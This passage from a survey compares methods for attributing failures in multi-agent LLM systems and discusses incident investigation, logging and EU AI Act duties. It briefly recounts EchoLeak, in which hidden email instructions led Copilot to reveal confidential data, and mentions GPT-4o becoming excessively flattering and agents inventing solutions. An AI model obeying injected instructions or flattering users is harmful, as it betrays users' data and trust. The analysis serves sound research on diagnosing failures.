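Zhang, Wang and colleagues used these labels to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers for each trace, each with its reasoning, an agent and a step. Training then makes the answers that score better than the others in the group more likely. The score is

R = F · [λ · r_step + (1 − λ) · r_agent],

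where F is 1 if the answer has the required format and 0 if not, r_agent is 1 for the right agent and 0 for any other, and λ is 0.5. The reward for the step depends on the distance between the chosen step t and the labelled step t*:

r_step = exp(−(t − t*)² / 2σ²), with σ = 1.

An exact answer gets a step reward of 1, an answer one step away gets 0.61, and one two steps away gets 0.14. In the museum run, if the label is "Orchestrator, step 1", the answer "Searcher, step 2" scores 0.30 in total, and "Orchestrator, step 5" scores 0.50 solely for naming the right agent. Partial credit gives the model something to learn from before it can find the exact step.

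### AgenTracer against the large models of 2025

Given the correct answer to the user's question, AgenTracer identified the labelled step in 42.9% of the short Who&When traces and 20.7% of the long ones. Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest of the large models at this task, scored 40.7% and 17.2%. AgenTracer's lead amounts to about three of the 126 short traces and two of the 58 long ones. Without the correct answer, it fell to 37.3% on short traces, slightly behind Claude's 38.8%. AgenTracer had a clearer lead in identifying the agent on long traces, where it scored 69.1% to Claude's 56.9% with the correct answer.

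In one example, a team of agents had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula. The untrained Qwen3-8B attributed the team's failure to a coding error at step 6. AgenTracer traced it to step 2, where the web agent had fetched a file with the wrong date. The date error became apparent only at step 11.

The trained model has eight billion parameters and matches much larger ones, which is impressive. But its gain over the untrained model probably overstates how much it learned about failures. The untrained model found only 4.0% of the failure steps in short traces, far below chance, perhaps because it miscounted the steps, as other models do with the same all-at-once prompt. Training may partly have taught it to number steps correctly.

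The test also partly resembled the training data. GAIA supplied some of the training tasks and the questions for 128 of the 184 Who&When traces, so some questions may appear in both. The training frameworks included AutoGen, and the short traces come from AG2, a later version of it. The training frameworks did not include Magentic-One, the source of the long traces.

Nobody seems to have independently rerun AgenTracer. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* repeats its published scores, and Luo and colleagues did not include it when they reran ten other methods under one setup. One of those ten, A2P, allows an indirect comparison. It is a single prompt that asks the judge to propose a cause, imagine correcting it and predict the result. When the judge was GLM-5.3-Flash, a 2026 model, and was given the correct answers, A2P found 50.0% of the faulty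 steps in short traces and 20.7% in long ones. AgenTracer did worse on the short traces and the same on the long ones.

### Following an error through the trace

Other methods use an untrained model but give it a map of the run. EMFA, the method introduced in *Error-Propagation Modeling*, works like this:

1. The model lists what a correct answer must satisfy, using only the user's question, and finds the step where the failure became visible.
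2. It divides the trace into subtasks and links each step that produced information to the steps that used it.
3. A program follows these links backward from the visible failure. The model then goes through the linked steps in order and marks where an error entered, spread, changed or disappeared.
4. The model separately looks for loops, in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress.
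5. It picks at most two suspects from the links and two from the loops, then judges which repair would have prevented the failure.

In the museum run, the links lead from 4,000 back to the division, the Searcher's report and the Orchestrator's request. When the model then reads forward, it should detect that "financial" disappeared at step 1 and that the later steps only passed the error on.

Using GPT-4o, and without being given the correct answers, EMFA found 50.0% of the steps in short traces and 32.8% in long ones. Removing the search for loops mainly hurt accuracy on short traces, which fell to 33.3%. Three newer open models did worse, finding about 40% of the steps in short traces and 25% to 29% in long ones. One possible reason is that the prompts suit GPT-4o or this benchmark unusually well. They include rules for recurring disputes, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a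 plan or the one that carried it out. The paper tests EMFA only on Who&When, so its results can't rule this out.

DCFA also maps how steps depend on each other, but it uses the correct answer to choose which step caused the failure. A model corrects the steps in order, predicts the team's final answer after each correction, and checks how much closer it comes to the correct one. DCFA doesn't rerun the system, so these improvements are only predictions. Wang, Wang and colleagues describe a run in which a team had to find the missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. The WebSurfer returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the Orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and an assistant made up a solution at step 12. DCFA correctly chose step 12, where the predicted improvement was largest.

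### Checking for particular faults

Asking about one possible fault at a time is easier than asking what went wrong in general. *VerifyMAS* turns each of MAST's 14 failure modes into a statement, such as "An agent deviated from the specified task requirements". A model reads the whole trace and decides whether the trace supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. The model names the agents responsible only if the trace supports the statement.

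This helps more with identifying the kind of error than with identifying the agent. On Who&When, GPT-4.1's F1 for the kind of error rose from 7.0% to 13.1%, but its agent F1 barely changed, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's agent F1 fell from 55.6% to 43.3%. On Aegis, GPT-4.1's agent F1 rose from 37.5% to 49.5%, but blaming every agent scores almost as well there, so the gain may come partly from naming more agents. In the museum run, the trace could support several statements about different agents, and the method does not determine which fault was decisive.

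*AgentRx* derives its checks from the system and the run instead of from a fixed list. A model turns the tools' specifications, and any written policy, into constraints on the whole run, and adds more at each step based on what has happened so far. Each constraint specifies when it applies and what must then be true, and either a program or a model checks it. A judge then reads the trace along with the violations and the evidence for each.

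For example, a shop assistant told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. A constraint that counted the options in the tool's result showed that this number was wrong.

With GPT-5, the list of violations raised step accuracy from 29.9% to 42.7% on 39 simulated customer-service runs. On 44 Magentic-One runs, the best version scored 36.4%, against 32.6% without the added evidence. A real violation can also mislead the judge. In one run, the Orchestrator treated a PDF as downloaded when it was not, but the checks drew the judge's attention to a content filter that blocked the team much later.

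### A classifier with 65,000 parameters

Li, Bei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning*, question whether attribution needs a large language model. Their program, AFANet, treats a trace as a network of turns. It describes each turn by its meaning, as encoded by a small text model, and by how much its vocabulary differs from that of the previous turn, the agent's other turns and the whole conversation. It links neighbouring turns and turns by the same agent, then adds information from the linked turns to each turn's description. Finally, it combines each agent's turns and scores the agent for every kind of error.

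AFANet has 65,000 parameters and classifies the whole Who&When collection in 0.37 seconds once the traces have been prepared, while a seven-billion-parameter model takes 108 seconds. AFANet learned from Aegis's training traces, and its agent F1 on Aegis was 74.2%, compared with 37.5% for GPT-4.1. On Who&When, its agent F1 fell to 37.9%, below the 40.9% that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored without training for the task.

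The links contributed little on Aegis, where AFANet still scored 71.3% without any. Removing the measures of unusual vocabulary and other text statistics lowered the score to 65.9%. AFANet may therefore have learned more about what injected errors look like in Aegis than about how errors spread between agents.

### Comparing many runs of the same task

Programmers often locate a bug by checking which lines of code run more often in failed tests than in successful ones. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, apply this idea to agents in a method called FAMAS. The system repeats the failed task many times, and FAMAS scores each suspect by the patterns of agents and actions across the runs. It has its own formula, but a standard one from software testing, the Ochiai score, illustrates the principle:

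suspiciousness = f / √(F · (f + s)),

where f and s are the numbers of failed and successful runs that contain an action, and F is the number of failed runs.

Suppose the museum team repeats its task 100 times, with the failure rates from the earlier example:

| Action | Failed runs | Successful runs | Suspiciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator omits "financial" | 18 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Searcher reports only 1,200,000 | 18 | 0 | 1.00 |
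| Calculator divides by 300 | 18 | 82 | 0.42 |

The score correctly ranks the division as least suspicious, but it ranks the Searcher's report above the request that led to it. An action that passes on an error can match the failures more closely than the action that introduced it, because some of the original errors never reach the final answer.

Ge, Xie and colleagues report that FAMAS did better on Who&When than all 12 methods they compared it with. But FAMAS needs the correct answer, and a developer has to pay for the repeated runs and make sure they don't repeat harmful actions.

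### Scores on Who&When

The table gives the share of traces in which each method identified the labelled agent or step. "Rerun" marks results that Luo and colleagues obtained by running other researchers' methods. CHIEF also maps how steps depend on each other. CoLFA is Luo and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Base model | Correct answer given? | Agent, short traces | Step, short traces | Agent, long traces | Step, long traces |
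|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer | Qwen3-8B, trained | Yes | 69.6% | 42.9% | 69.1% | 20.7% |
| AgenTracer | Qwen3-8B, trained | No | 63.7% | 37.3% | 63.8% | 20.7% |
| All-at-once | Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 51.1% | 38.8% | 50.0% | 19.0% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | No | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| EMFA | Qwen3.5-397B | No | 56.3% | 39.7% | 72.4% | 29.3% |
| DCFA | GPT-5 | Yes | – | 47.6% | – | 24.1% |
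| DCFA, rerun | GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 59.5% | 43.7% | 56.9% | 20.7% |
| CHIEF, rerun | GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 64.3% | 41.3% | 56.9% | 10.3% |
| A2P, rerun | GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 64.3% | 50.0% | 56.9% | 20.7% |
| CoLFA | GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 68.3% | 54.8% | 62.1% | 29.3% |
| AgentRx | GPT-5 | No | – | – | 71.2% | 36.4% |

The AgentRx row is not comparable with any other because it covers 44 of the 58 long traces and uses new labels, which mark the first failure the run did not recover from. In one of these traces, the Orchestrator got past the error labelled in Who&When by switching from the WebSurfer to the FileSurfer, and the run failed later because of an invented file path. The table leaves out AFANet and VerifyMAS, which report F1 but not step accuracy, and FAMAS, which needs many runs instead of one trace.

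Rows with the correct answer are also not strictly comparable to rows without it. The four GLM-5.3-Flash rows are the fairest comparison because they share a model and a setup. Among them, the two methods that build dependency maps, DCFA and CHIEF, did no better than the single A2P prompt. CoLFA correctly attributed six more short traces and five more long ones than A2P, though Luo and colleagues may have tuned their own method more carefully than the others.

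Published scores can also change a great deal when other researchers rerun a method. CHIEF's published step accuracy, without access to the tasks' correct answers, is 45.6% on short traces and 29.3% on long ones. In the rerun, its step accuracy on long traces was only 10.3%, even with access to the answers.

### What training adds

Training helps most on failures like those in the training data. Li, Bei and colleagues list published results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on Aegis. Its agent F1 rose from 35.8% to 76.5% on Aegis, but only from 49.9% to 51.1% on Who&When. When they repeated the fine-tuning, the model reached only 41.0% on Aegis. A smaller model transferred better in their tests, with its F1 on Who&When rising from 46.3% to 56.8%.

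The training task also matters. *VerifyMAS* reports training seven-billion-parameter models on ten kinds of failure and testing them on four others. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered F1 on the new kinds from 30.6% to 12.9%. Training a model to test statements against a trace raised F1 from 37.0% to 40.1%, presumably because the model could read a description of a failure it had never seen.

AgenTracer's results on unfamiliar systems are more encouraging than AFANet's. The failures in Who&When are natural, so AgenTracer cannot have found their causes by recognising injected text, as some fine-tuned judges do. It also did about as well on Magentic-One's runs (20.7%) as on new programming runs from its own training systems (18.9%). But Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not train separate versions on only repaired runs and only sabotaged runs, so nobody knows how much the injected errors helped.

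A trained tracer also takes less compute to use. Zhang, Wang and colleagues needed thousands of labelled runs and a server with eight H100 processors to train theirs, but the finished model reads each trace only once. It is small enough for a company to run on its own machines, which keeps private traces in-house.

Structural methods need no training, but they can take a lot of time, tokens or money to run. DCFA takes about 300 seconds and 32,000 tokens per trace. Its first stage by itself takes 32 seconds and 13,000 tokens, and is only about three points less accurate. AgentRx costs $0.18 per trace in its cheaper version, against $0.05 for the judge alone. CoLFA needs only about 7,000 tokens on Who&When. For a developer who can use a current commercial model, CoLFA or a prompt like A2P is therefore probably a better starting point than training a tracer.

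### Does a better attribution lead to a better repair?

The most direct evidence comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who gave AgenTracer's reasoning about a failed run to the agents before their next attempt. They did this for three rounds with three systems, without showing AgenTracer the correct answers. Performance gains ranged from 4.8% for OWL on GAIA to 14.2% for MaAS on mathematics problems.

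They compared this with Self-Refine and CRITIC, two general feedback methods, both using GPT-4.1. After three rounds, CRITIC had made MaAS 5.5% worse on GAIA. Extra attempts alone therefore don't guarantee an improvement, although bad feedback could have cancelled out their gains.

AgenTracer also finds the labelled step more often than GPT-4.1 does, so better attribution coincided with better repair here, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. The team received a whole explanation, which may have contained useful advice even when it named the wrong step, and Self-Refine and CRITIC don't look for a decisive step.

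A fairer test would have the same team of agents try again with an explanation about the right step, with a similarly long and detailed explanation about a plausible wrong step, and with no explanation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report no such test, and Luo and colleagues say that the effect of CoLFA's attributions on repair still needs testing. Without such a test, a gain of a few points in step accuracy is weak evidence that repairs will improve.

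## What can attribution contribute when a deployed system causes an incident?

A developer who misreads a failed test run makes the wrong repair. When a deployed system harms someone, the injured person, the companies involved and the authorities also want to know who is responsible. Attribution methods don't answer that question directly, because they identify agents and steps, and an agent can't be fined or sued.

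### Three questions about one incident

In a hypothetical case, a clinic uses three agents to renew prescriptions. The Records agent, supplied by one company, summarises the patient's file. The Prescriber, supplied by another, drafts a prescription from the summary, and a third agent sends it to the pharmacy. One patient's file lists a penicillin allergy, but the summary doesn't mention it. The Prescriber drafts a prescription for a penicillin, and the patient ends up in hospital.

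An investigator has to find out which component's action led to the harm, which component failed in its assigned role, and which person or organisation is answerable. The same summary can lead to different answers:

| What the investigator finds | Did the Records agent fail in its role? | Whose conduct to examine first |
|---|---|---|
| Its instructions required allergies, and it left this one out | Yes | The company that supplied it |
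| The clinic had rewritten its instructions to cover current medicines only | No | The clinic |
| It began dropping the ends of long files after an update to the underlying model | Yes | The model's developer, and the supplier if it installed the update without testing |

A method that looks for the earliest correction that would have made the run succeed would identify the Records agent's summary in all three cases. This answers the first question and, together with the role instructions, helps answer the second. The third question also depends on contracts, what each company knew, and what the law required of it. An organisation may be accountable even if every agent followed its instructions, as the clinic may be in the second case.

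The law already places its duties on people and organisations. The EU's AI Act defines a "provider" as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" is one that uses a system under its own authority. Both definitions appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an annotated text of the Act's incident-reporting rule. A company that assembles the clinic's team of agents and sells it under its own brand could therefore be the provider of the whole system without having built any of the models.

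### What evidence an investigation needs

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose a method for identifying three kinds of cause, modelled on accident investigation in fields such as aviation. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next, such as its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, and the term does not imply a human-like mind.

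Cognitive errors immediately precede the harm, but the other two kinds of factor produce them. If the Records agent overlooked the allergy, the investigator should also ask whether the file was too long for it or the instructions were too vague. Finding the cause also shows who can fix the problem, since the clinic can shorten a file but only the developer can retrain a model.

Ezell and colleagues list the records that would reveal each kind of cause. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, gives more detail on permissions and delegation. Applied to the clinic, their lists come to roughly this:

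| Evidence | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs of every component | Whether the Records agent had the allergy in front of it |
| Role instructions | Whether reporting allergies was its job |
| Exact model and software versions, with a log of changes | Whether an update came before the failure |
| Tool results, errors, and the state of the data before and after | Whether the whole file loaded |
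| Permissions, the rule applied, and who granted them | Whether the third agent could send a prescription without a doctor's approval |
| Agent identities and the chain of delegation | Whose agent wrote each message, and on whose behalf |

The models' written reasoning can help too, though Ezell and colleagues warn that it doesn't always match how a model reached its answer. The change log matters because even a developer with complete access may struggle to find a cause. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI wrote that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem.

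Deployed systems often keep much less than this. OpenTelemetry's conventions make recording the text of messages optional, and a company may soon delete what it does record. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered to store nothing for approved customers. If the clinic took six weeks to connect the patient's illness with the prescription, the model company's copy could be gone. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period, extending it when an investigation begins, and keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious.

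Outsiders have even less information, because public incident databases draw on news articles and voluntary reports, which rarely include logs. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the problem with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed after researchers reported it. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public information shows that the surrounding software neither caught the instructions nor blocked the output, but not whether Copilot mistook them for the user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Those faults might need different repairs. Copilot is a single assistant from a single company. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that when agents have different owners, the reasons for a failure may be spread across several owners' systems, and no one party can see them all.

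### Telling the origin from the symptom

A log can make it obvious that a run failed and still be useless for finding where the failure began. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) measured this in simulated workflows where nine kinds of component, including a planner, a retriever and a memory, help update a single record, such as an order.

In a faulty run, one component selects a reference to the wrong order. The reference is valid, so nothing looks amiss until a later component looks it up. The update then succeeds on the wrong order, and a final check reports the mismatch. Zhu and Pu made 216 faulty runs and 96 clean ones, and gave five language models the same runs with different parts of the record removed:

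| What the models could read | Detecting that a run failed (F1) | Naming the step where the fault began |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 99.3% to 100% | 33.8% to 97.2% |
| Only fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry's conventions | 99.5% to 100% | At most 0.5% |
| Contents blanked out | 78.9% to 100% | At most 0.5% |
| Order, type and status of events, and the links between them | 82.7% to 100% | 0% |

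With the OpenTelemetry fields, 99% of the answers named the update to the wrong order, which is the symptom. Zhu and Pu chose those fields conservatively, and a developer who opts in to recording message text would have more evidence to work from.

They then removed one kind of information at a time. Without the content of the decisions, no model found the origin of any fault. The test's design explains part of this result, because the faults come in pairs that differ only in which component chose the wrong reference. Without that content, the two records in a pair are identical, so no reader could be right about more than half of the faults. The models scored zero rather than close to half because 98% of their answers named the step that looked up the reference.

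Removing the tools' inputs and the state changes from the record did not lower accuracy for four of the five models, and in some cases raised it, so more logging is not always better. A record of only the decisions, who made them, what each reference pointed to, and the result of the final check was enough for 86% to 100% accuracy.

The identical pairs also allowed a test of whether models admit that they cannot know. Zhu and Pu showed them detailed records that fitted two different origins equally well and told them to say when the evidence was insufficient. A second prompt also told them to try to rule out the alternatives first. The table gives the share of cases in which each model named a single origin anyway:

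| Model | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

With the second prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer 34% of the cases that did have an answer, up from 24%. No model named an origin in any ambiguous case when the records were sparse, so the danger seems to come from records that look complete.

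These faults are artificial and nearly all of one type, so the high scores on full records don't predict how well the models would do on real incidents. On 218 natural failures from TraceElephant, the same five models identified the labelled step in only 10% to 24% of cases with full records, and in none with the contents blanked out. Zhu and Pu had shortened the longest inputs in the full records.

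### Scoring the record itself

An investigator would like to know whether a record is good enough before drawing conclusions from it. In July 2026 Solozobov proposed a measure of this, called reconstructability. The design covers eight properties of a decision, among them what the agent did, what permission it had, who was responsible, and whether anyone could replay it. Each property has a fixed list of required evidence, and its score is the share of that list that the record contains and ties to the decision in question:

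r = (required items present) / (required items).

The headline figure is the lowest score among the properties a claim depends on. This is sensible because ample evidence on one point can't make up for missing evidence on another. If the clinic had kept eleven of twelve necessary items, an average would be 0.92 even if the missing item were the text the Records agent read.

The software Solozobov released is cruder. It runs twelve checks on a whole trace, scores each 1, 0.5 or 0, and averages the results. A coding session that passed three checks, partly passed five and failed four scored (3 + 2.5) / 12 = 0.458. Only one of the three passes came from the trace. Of the other two, one came from the person running the software and the other from a statement the software adds itself.

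The three real traces scored 0.458, 0.458 and 0.667, and a synthetic one built for the purpose scored 0.833. None of the four met the conditions for replay. Four hand-picked traces, none of them from an incident, can't show what companies typically keep, and nobody has tested whether the lists of required evidence are the right ones. The released checks also cover responsibility only indirectly. Investigators could usefully borrow the option of a verdict that the evidence is insufficient, which most attribution methods don't offer.

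### What the EU's AI Act requires in late 2026

The AI Act regulates most strictly the systems it classes as high-risk. These are systems for certain sensitive uses, which Annex III of the Act lists, and systems in products that already fall under EU safety law, which Annex I lists. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules for them. The duties most relevant to an investigation now have these dates:

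| Duty of the provider | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 |
| Build systems that log events automatically (Article 12) | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| Keep those logs for at least six months (Article 19) | The same two dates |

The duty to report has thus taken effect well before the duty to keep the records that would explain an incident. It is unclear how widely the reporting duty applies in the meantime, because the Omnibus also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists incident reporting as in force since August for one group of Annex I products, but doesn't resolve this uncertainty.

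Under Article 73, a provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The causal link is to the system as a whole, so the clinic's provider wouldn't have to know which agent was at fault before reporting.

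Attribution becomes relevant afterwards, when the provider must investigate and take corrective action. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Replaying the run on a separate copy should comply with this rule, but rewriting the live Records agent's instructions to see whether the problem goes away might not.

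The EU's AI Office handles some incidents because it supervises, with some exceptions, systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It can order companies to retain data and explain their systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make it easier for a company to name a probable cause early. Consumer organisations can also now bring collective actions under the Act, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing.

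Even after the logging duty takes effect, the required logs may not contain what someone investigating a team needs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight. In the clinic, such a log could record that a doctor clicked "approve" but not whether the doctor had been able to see the allergy.

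### How much weight an automated verdict can bear

Current judges identify the step labelled as the mistake in about half of short traces and a third of longer ones, so a single verdict is poor evidence against a company. A bigger problem is that judges find late mistakes much more often than early ones, and when records lack detail, nearly all of them name the symptom rather than the cause. In the clinic, judges would probably blame the Prescriber wrongly, because its draft contains the visibly dangerous drug.

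A short calculation with invented figures shows what this bias does to the value of a verdict. Suppose the investigator initially thinks the Records agent and the Prescriber equally likely to be at fault. The judge names the Prescriber in 90% of the cases where the Prescriber is at fault, and also in 60% of those where the Records agent is. If it names the Prescriber, the probability that this is right rises only from 50% to

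0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

If the judge names the Records agent, the probability that it is right is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. The judge's overall accuracy of 65% is not the probability that either verdict is right. A verdict against the less visible agent deserves more weight, but working out how much requires knowing how the judge errs on similar incidents. For most deployed systems, no one has measured that.

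Poor records could also protect the company that kept them. In Zhu and Pu's test, removing the decisions moved the blame to a later step. If the Records agent's supplier logged almost nothing and the Prescriber's supplier logged everything, a judge would have plenty of text to find fault with in the Prescriber's log but little basis for questioning the summary. Treating the better-documented agent as more likely to be at fault would reward companies for logging less.

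Replacing the language model with fixed rules makes verdicts repeatable but not necessarily correct, so automatic accusations still need checking. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a commercial program that checks each handoff against a written contract and can halt the team. The first version of the paper reported improvements in all six simulated workflows, but in three of them the scoring had counted any early halt as a defect caught. Elina then reviewed all 94 halts by hand and found that 35 were false alarms caused by faults in the checker, not by the agents. In the hospital workflow, 16 of the 22 halts had no verified defect. When the unexplained halts were counted as failed work, the checked teams did worse than the unchecked ones in four of the six workflows.

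### Using attribution to direct investigators

The same error rates are much easier to accept when a person checks the result. A wrong lead costs an investigator some reading time, whereas a wrong finding can cost a company its contract or leave an injured patient without compensation. And some help is necessary, because no one can read hundreds of long traces closely. An investigation could use attribution like this:

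1. Ask every company involved to preserve its logs, instructions and software versions, before routine deletion removes them.
2. Have a model list several candidate steps, quoting the text that supports each, and allow it to answer that the evidence is insufficient.
3. For each candidate, read what the agent received and what its role required. If its input was already wrong, move to the agent that sent it.
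4. Test the remaining candidates on an isolated copy of the system, with the original action repeated as a control.
5. Give whoever decides on liability the underlying records and test results, along with what is missing, and not just the name of an agent.

The third step is the main protection against blaming the most visible agent. In the clinic, a model might well rank the Prescriber first. An investigator who opened the Prescriber's input would see that the summary didn't mention the allergy, and would then check the Records agent's file and instructions.

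People can defer to a machine's suggestion, so at least one investigator should form a view before seeing the list.

Attribution may be most useful in the first few days after an incident, when its results are least certain. If it identifies a step as a possible cause and nobody logged that step's input, the investigator knows which company to ask for the input while a copy may still exist.
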